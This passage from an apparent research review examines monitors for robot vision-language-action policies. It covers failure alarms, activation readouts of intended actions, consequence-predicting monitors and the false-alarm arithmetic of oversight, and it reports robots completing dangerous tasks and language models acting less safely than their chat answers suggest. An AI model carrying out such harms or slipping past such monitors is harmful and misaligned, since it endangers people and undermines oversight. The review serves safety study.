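Even a perfectly timed alarm gives only the likelihood that the attempt will fail. It doesn't identify which action the robot is about to take or why that action is bad. The detector by Podolinsky and colleagues gives the most information, because it also predicts one of ten types of failure, such as a failed grasp, a failed placement or no progress. This could help an engineer choose a response. But the label "failed grasp" doesn't show whether the robot is about to grasp the rim or the handle, or which of them would work.

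Rogers and colleagues found an SAE feature that was highly active when the arm stayed nearly motionless beside its target, often a moka pot that it had reached but couldn't lift onto the stove. Of the 30 attempts in which this feature was most active, 29 failed. The feature seems to detect a grasp that is already failing rather than predict the failure in advance.

A failure score resembles an affordance as Graves and colleagues define it, because it predicts the outcome of the policy's own way of acting. But it makes no prediction for any other action, so it can't show that the sides of the mug would be safer to grasp than the handle. It also doesn't separate the robot's physical limits from the policy's weaknesses. The score might be equally high for a mug too wide for the gripper and for a graspable mug that the policy will miss because the mug is in an unfamiliar place.

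The score also depends on what the researchers counted as success. Buurmeijer and colleagues' robot arm lifted the mug with a finger in the coffee. A monitor trained to predict failed pickups would not be expected to flag this, because the arm did pick up the mug.

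## Would reading intended actions improve oversight?

A failure alarm does not go off when a robot succeeds at something dangerous, such as handing a knife to a child. Reading the robot's intended action might catch such cases, because a person or another program could judge the action before it happened. Whether this would work better than simpler checks depends on how much the activations reveal beyond the motor commands, the camera images and the instruction.

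### Succeeding at something dangerous

Roboticists use the term semantic safety for the common-sense rules a robot should follow around people. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) gives examples: a robot shouldn't put a soft toy on a hot stove, serve peanuts to someone with a nut allergy, or point a knife at a person. A robot can break any of these rules while moving smoothly.

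Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested whether VLAs respond to such differences in *HazardArena*. They paired each dangerous task with safe ones that need the same movement, such as inserting an object into a harmless slot instead of a power socket. They fine-tuned π0 on safe demonstrations only and ran it on a real Franka arm, 100 times per instruction. When told to hand something to a baby (a soft mannequin), the arm completed the safe version in 89% of attempts and the dangerous one in 82%. Across five kinds of task, the averages were 46.0% and 39.6%, so π0 applied the movements it had learned almost regardless of the danger.

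Counting only completed harm makes weak policies look safe, because they may drop the object at the last moment. Chen and colleagues therefore also record whether the robot reaches a "commit" stage, after which the harm is nearly irreversible. In simulation, π0 completed the dangerous action in 33% of attempts but reached the commit stage in 61%.

Robots can also complete a task while using too much force or disturbing other objects. *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) checked LIBERO attempts against physical limits, such as 200 newtons of contact force, 15 degrees of tilt for a carried object and 5 mm of movement for an object the robot should leave alone. Fifteen policies completed more than 90% of their tasks, but each broke at least one limit in 18% to 28% of attempts.

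The language models that plan tasks for robots have a similar problem. In *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* (2026), the best of 23 planners failed to produce a valid plan for only 0.4% of tasks, but produced dangerous plans for 28.3%. Asking a model about safety beforehand may not reveal this danger. *SayDo* (2026) compares how six recent models behave in chat and when controlling a simulated robot. On a hazardous task labelled "fridge", they were unsafe in 18% of chats about an imagined situation and in 50% of episodes with the robot. On a task involving a culture spill, the rate rose from 37% to 98%, while on a third task it never exceeded 7%. A model's answers in chat can be a poor guide to its next action, which is one reason to look for the intended action itself.

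### What has to be true for a readout to help

Suppose an oversight system reads a VLA's activations and displays "about to lift the mug by the rim". This would improve oversight if five things were true:

1. The activations determine the coming action before the robot carries it out.
2. A readout can express the action in terms that people understand.
3. The readout tells people more than the action chunk does, or tells them sooner.
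4. It stays accurate with new tasks, objects and rooms.
5. Enough time remains to intervene.

There is good evidence that activations determine the action over a short period. Overwriting late activations in π0.5 changed which task a real arm attempted, and editing a few features at the noun in an instruction redirected MolmoAct2's reach to another object. But a robot that computes a new chunk of actions every half second doesn't have to choose the whole grasp in advance. Buurmeijer and colleagues point out that the eventual grasp may not be distinguishable early in an attempt, and that later edits can't undo a choice the robot has already made. The random noise in flow matching may also influence the choice. A calibrated readout would then give only a probability, such as 60% for a rim grasp, and might become confident only when the gripper was almost at the object.

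### From activations to words

Wen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SAFE-Dict*, come closest to a readout that people can understand. For each of many concepts, such as "gasoline" or "knife", a language model writes instructions that mention it. The researchers run these through the VLA and find the direction in which the resulting activations vary most. While the robot works, the method approximates the current activations as a weighted sum of a few of these directions. The danger score is

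*s* = *w*₁|*z*₁| + *w*₂|*z*₂| + …

where *z* is how strongly a concept is present and *w*, between 0 and 1, is how harmful the language model judged it to be. Suppose "gasoline" has a harmfulness of 0.9 and a strength of 0.8, and "stove" has 0.5 and 0.4. The score is 0.72 + 0.20 = 0.92. This exceeds the usual threshold of 0.85, so the method weakens the most dangerous concepts in the activations by 60%.

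On LIBERO tasks with added hazards, such as putting a can of gasoline on a lit stove, this cut the attack success rate for π0.5 from 86.3% to 9.1%. Success on ordinary tasks fell only from 79.4% to 76.9%.

However, most of the dictionary's entries are things, not actions. One of the sentences used to find the "gasoline" direction is an instruction to move a gasoline can away from a heater for safety. A score that rises with "gasoline" can't distinguish this from moving the can towards the heater. The instructions in these LIBERO tests also name the hazard, so a simple word filter might have caught many of them. On these tests, Wen and colleagues compare their method with a safety prompt, which left the attack success rate at 44.5%, but not with a word filter.

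Better labels would describe the outcome the robot is about to cause. In *Act with Intent* (2026), a teacher model describes video segments of about 1.6 seconds, writing one sentence for each on what changes for the objects and leaving out the details of the movement. The paper uses these sentences to train a VLA, but researchers could also train a probe to predict them before the arm moves. A person could then approve or reject a prediction such as "The mug leaves the table, held by its rim."

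Somebody still has to judge whether the intended action is safe. Handing peanuts to a guest is harmless unless the guest has an allergy, and the network may have no information about that. Engineers also cannot assume that the VLA recognises danger. Vo and Phung (2026), in *Beyond Behaviour*, showed three VLAs about 1,500 videos of household accidents and measured how unusual the changes in their activations were. The changes peaked when the harm became visible, mainly in the vision and language parts of the networks. But controlling for movement and changes in appearance removed about two-thirds of the difference, so much of the response was to these visual changes.

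Vo and Phung also found that the models' first predicted actions mostly moved the gripper towards the danger. They didn't compare these with actions in calm scenes, so the danger may not have influenced the direction. The finding still suggests that a signal in the backbone doesn't necessarily make the robot hold back.

### What the next 0.4 seconds already reveal

Engineers can read the robot's planned actions for the next 0.4 seconds directly from an eight-action chunk, so an internal readout improves oversight only if it reveals the target or purpose beyond those actions.

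Suppose the gripper is moving at 20 cm per second towards a mug 40 cm away, and a knife lies 10 cm to one side of the mug. The gripper would reach the mug in two seconds, but the chunk covers only the first 8 cm. By the end of the chunk, straight paths to the mug and the knife are only 2 cm apart. Software that extended the path could perhaps guess the target from this, and its guess would improve as the gripper approached. The readout would be useful if it identified the knife sooner or revealed what the arm would do once it held the knife. None of the monitoring studies described so far compares a readout of the target with a guess made by extending the path.

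The instruction is another readily available source of information, and when the danger is in the request itself, there is little need to look for it in the activations. Chen and colleagues gave an outside vision-language model the camera image and the instruction, and let it have the robot hold still instead of taking an action it judged dangerous. Averaged over seven kinds of hazard, the model caught 77% of the dangerous tasks and wrongly flagged 10% of the safe ones. It caught every electrical, fire and privacy hazard but none of the hazards to property, such as throwing away valuables.

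A VLA doesn't always follow its instruction, as Jiang and colleagues found when they changed the object's name. A judge may approve the instruction "pick up the banana" while the arm heads for a knife. A readout of the actual target could expose the mismatch before the arm's path did, which is probably the best reason to want one. A second reason is that many instructions leave the choice of object open. A robot told to "put something in the blender" might pick the banana, which is harmless, or the fork, which is dangerous.

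For either purpose, the probe has to read the target the policy is using. Jiang and colleagues' probes decoded the name in the instruction even when the arm went elsewhere, so using them as safety readouts would have given false reassurance.

### New settings and too little time

A readout will be most useful in situations its designers didn't foresee, but the evidence is weakest there. When Wen and colleagues built their dictionary from a different dataset, the attack success rate on the LIBERO hazards fell from 73.4% to 27.6%, compared with 10.9% for a dictionary built for those tasks. This test used a vision-language model instead of a VLA. They acknowledge that the method may miss hazards the dictionary doesn't include. A grasp probe could fail less visibly. If it had learned "approach from the right" instead of "handle", it would still give confident answers in a kitchen where the handles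 pointed left.

A linear readout takes little computing time. Buurmeijer and colleagues' method for reading and steering π0.5 adds about 1% to the time the model needs. A person, however, will probably need more than 0.4 seconds to read a warning, understand it and press a button, so a program has to handle any danger that becomes readable only in the current chunk. People could respond to a readout that came two seconds before contact, but only if they were already watching.

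Stopping a robot isn't always safe. If the arm freezes while tilting a full mug, the coffee keeps pouring. The system would need to choose a response that suits the action, such as turning the mug upright, and a readout of the action is more useful for that choice than a failure score alone.

### Predicting what the action will cause

A rival approach predicts the effects of the proposed commands without using the policy's activations. In *ReAP*, Liu, Qing and colleagues (2026) train a monitor with two parts. The first gives the current camera images a risk score. The second uses those images and the proposed action chunk to predict how the first part would encode the scene after the robot's next actions (one for OpenVLA, ten for the other policies), then scores that prediction in the same way. The monitor raises an alarm if either score passes its threshold. Checking a chunk adds about 14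 milliseconds, in which a gripper moving at 20 cm per second travels about 3 mm.

In one run on long LIBERO tasks, the monitor flagged 51 of π0's 60 failures and raised false alarms in 3 of 90 successful attempts. With OpenVLA, it flagged 62 of 75 failures but also 21 of 75 successes. When it caught a failure, the alarm came before the failure began, on average by 8% of the attempt's length for OpenVLA and 4.5% for π0. Alarms from SAFE's summed scores, which are based on activations, came after the failure began, by 5% for OpenVLA and 2% for π0. These timings are approximate because a vision-language model estimated when each failure began.

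The proposed action matters to the prediction. When Liu and colleagues replaced it with one from another attempt at the same task, the second part of the monitor scored 0.62 on their main measure, down from 0.68. That measure averages how much of a failed attempt remains when the alarm sounds (zero if it never does) and the share of successful attempts without a false alarm.

A monitor that never raised an alarm would score 0.50 on this measure. Both approaches did only slightly better on tasks left out of training. The full monitor, which predicts consequences, scored 0.57, and the two versions of SAFE, which read activations, scored 0.54 and 0.56.

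Other consequence monitors use a world model. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes models that produce a plausible future from those that also predict how the future changes with the action. Only the second kind can check an action. A model that always predicts a safely lifted mug gives a plausible future for most attempts, but it can't identify the ones that will fail. Liu and colleagues describe one such monitor, ContactGuard. When the gripper is about to close, it predicts the scene after contact and estimates whether the grasp will fail. This is close to estimating whether the object affords that grasp, although the estimate comes from the monitor and not from the policy.

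A readout might help fill two gaps in these monitors. First, they look only a short way ahead. Liu and colleagues' results for π0 got slightly worse when they predicted 20 or 30 actions ahead instead of ten, and a monitor has no commands to work from beyond the end of the chunk. To predict what happens after the arm picks up the knife, it would need to estimate what the arm will do next. Second, Liu and colleagues train on successes and failures, so smoothly handing a knife to a child would count as a success. Labels for the commit stage in HazardArena could be a better training target.

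### Limits, gates and refusals

Simple limits, such as clipping the motor commands, need no prediction, and a limit on force or speed works the same way in an unfamiliar kitchen. Buurmeijer and colleagues stress that their steering doesn't guarantee safety and could complement output filters.

Limits can't account for a task's purpose, though. Fan and colleagues had to switch off the tilt limit for putting a bottle in a wine rack, which requires tilting the bottle, using tags that people had assigned to each task. A household robot would need to select the right limits by itself, and a readout of "carrying" or "pouring" could help it decide whether a 15-degree limit applied. The instruction would often be enough to decide this, but less often in a task with many steps.

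Robot makers recommend several layers of protection. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device Model Card* advises developers to combine the VLA with a reasoning model for semantic safety and low-level controllers for preventing collisions and regulating force. Both work outside the VLA's activations. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) adds "thinking about safety before acting", and Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* compares the layers to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes that the others should cover. *LEASH* (2026) puts safety gates and a shared safety policy around the models that plan a robot's tasks. It reports less harm with every planner it tested, without loss of task success.

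A readout of intended actions would be another safeguard, most useful if it caught hazards that the others miss. There is some reason to expect this, since an outside judge uses the request and the scene, while a readout uses what the policy computes. However, if both learned about hazards from similar language models, as Wen and colleagues' dictionary did, they might miss the same ones.

Training the policy to refuse may achieve more than any of these. Chen and colleagues added automatically generated demonstrations in which the robot approaches, then returns to a safe position. On the real arm, dangerous completions fell from 39.6% to 0.4%, and success on the safe tasks stayed about the same. The remaining failures in simulation, which a monitor would have to catch, were mostly in tasks whose safe and dangerous versions look or sound alike, such as handing something to a baby.

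### One dangerous episode in a thousand

Suppose one episode in 1,000 is dangerous, and a monitor flags 95% of dangerous episodes and 5% of safe ones. The share of its alarms that are right is

(0.001 × 0.95) / (0.001 × 0.95 + 0.999 × 0.05) ≈ 0.019

or about 2%. The table gives the numbers for 100,000 episodes, of which 100 are dangerous. The last row uses the average rates of Chen and colleagues' outside judge.

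| Dangerous episodes flagged | Safe episodes flagged | True alarms | False alarms | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5% | 95 | 4,995 | 1.9% |
| 100% | 5% | 100 | 4,995 | 2.0% |
| 95% | 1% | 95 | 999 | 8.7% |
| 95% | 0.1% | 95 | 100 | 49% |
| 77% | 10% | 77 | 9,990 | 0.8% |

Cutting false alarms improves the result a great deal, while catching every dangerous episode barely changes it. Keeping false alarms low is difficult for a monitor that runs continuously. If it checks 40 chunks per episode and its errors are independent, it can flag at most about 0.13% of safe chunks to keep its false-alarm rate for whole episodes at 5%.

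The result also depends on what counts as dangerous. If 20% of episodes broke some limit, a rate within the range that Fan and colleagues found, 83% of the same monitor's alarms would be correct. Rare, serious harm is harder to monitor because a larger share of alarms would be false, and researchers will also have few real examples from which to estimate the detection rate.

### Responses that can tolerate false alarms

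If only 2% of a monitor's alarms are correct, it shouldn't stop the robot and call someone at every alarm. It could still be very useful for deciding which recordings people should review. Reviewers who watched the 5,090 flagged episodes would see 95 of the 100 dangerous ones, compared with about five if they watched the same number at random. Because the review happens afterward, nobody has to react within a second, and the monitor can use activations from the whole episode. This would be particularly valuable for competent harm, because reviewers would have no reason to open those episodes if the log recorded only success and failure.

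The system can also respond to an alarm by slowing the arm, which adds little time when the alarm is false. If each slowdown added five seconds, the 4,995 false alarms in the table would add about seven hours over 100,000 episodes. Two minutes of a person's time for each would total 166 hours. Slowing down also leaves more time for other checks. At 5 cm per second instead of 20, the gripper in the earlier example would need eight seconds to reach the knife.

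A slower, more careful model could use that time to check each alarm. *HomeSafe-Bench* (2026) describes a similar system for video, in which a fast component reacts immediately and a large vision-language model then examines the moments around the trigger. If the second model were as accurate as Chen and colleagues' judge and its mistakes were independent of the first monitor's, it would confirm 73 of the 95 true alarms and about 500 of the 4,995 false ones. Of the remaining alarms, 13% would be right. In practice, both models will often make mistakes on the same scenes, so the improvement would be smaller. An internal readout might be a good first stage because it is fast and could identify what the second model should check, such as whether the object the arm is about to pick up is really the banana.
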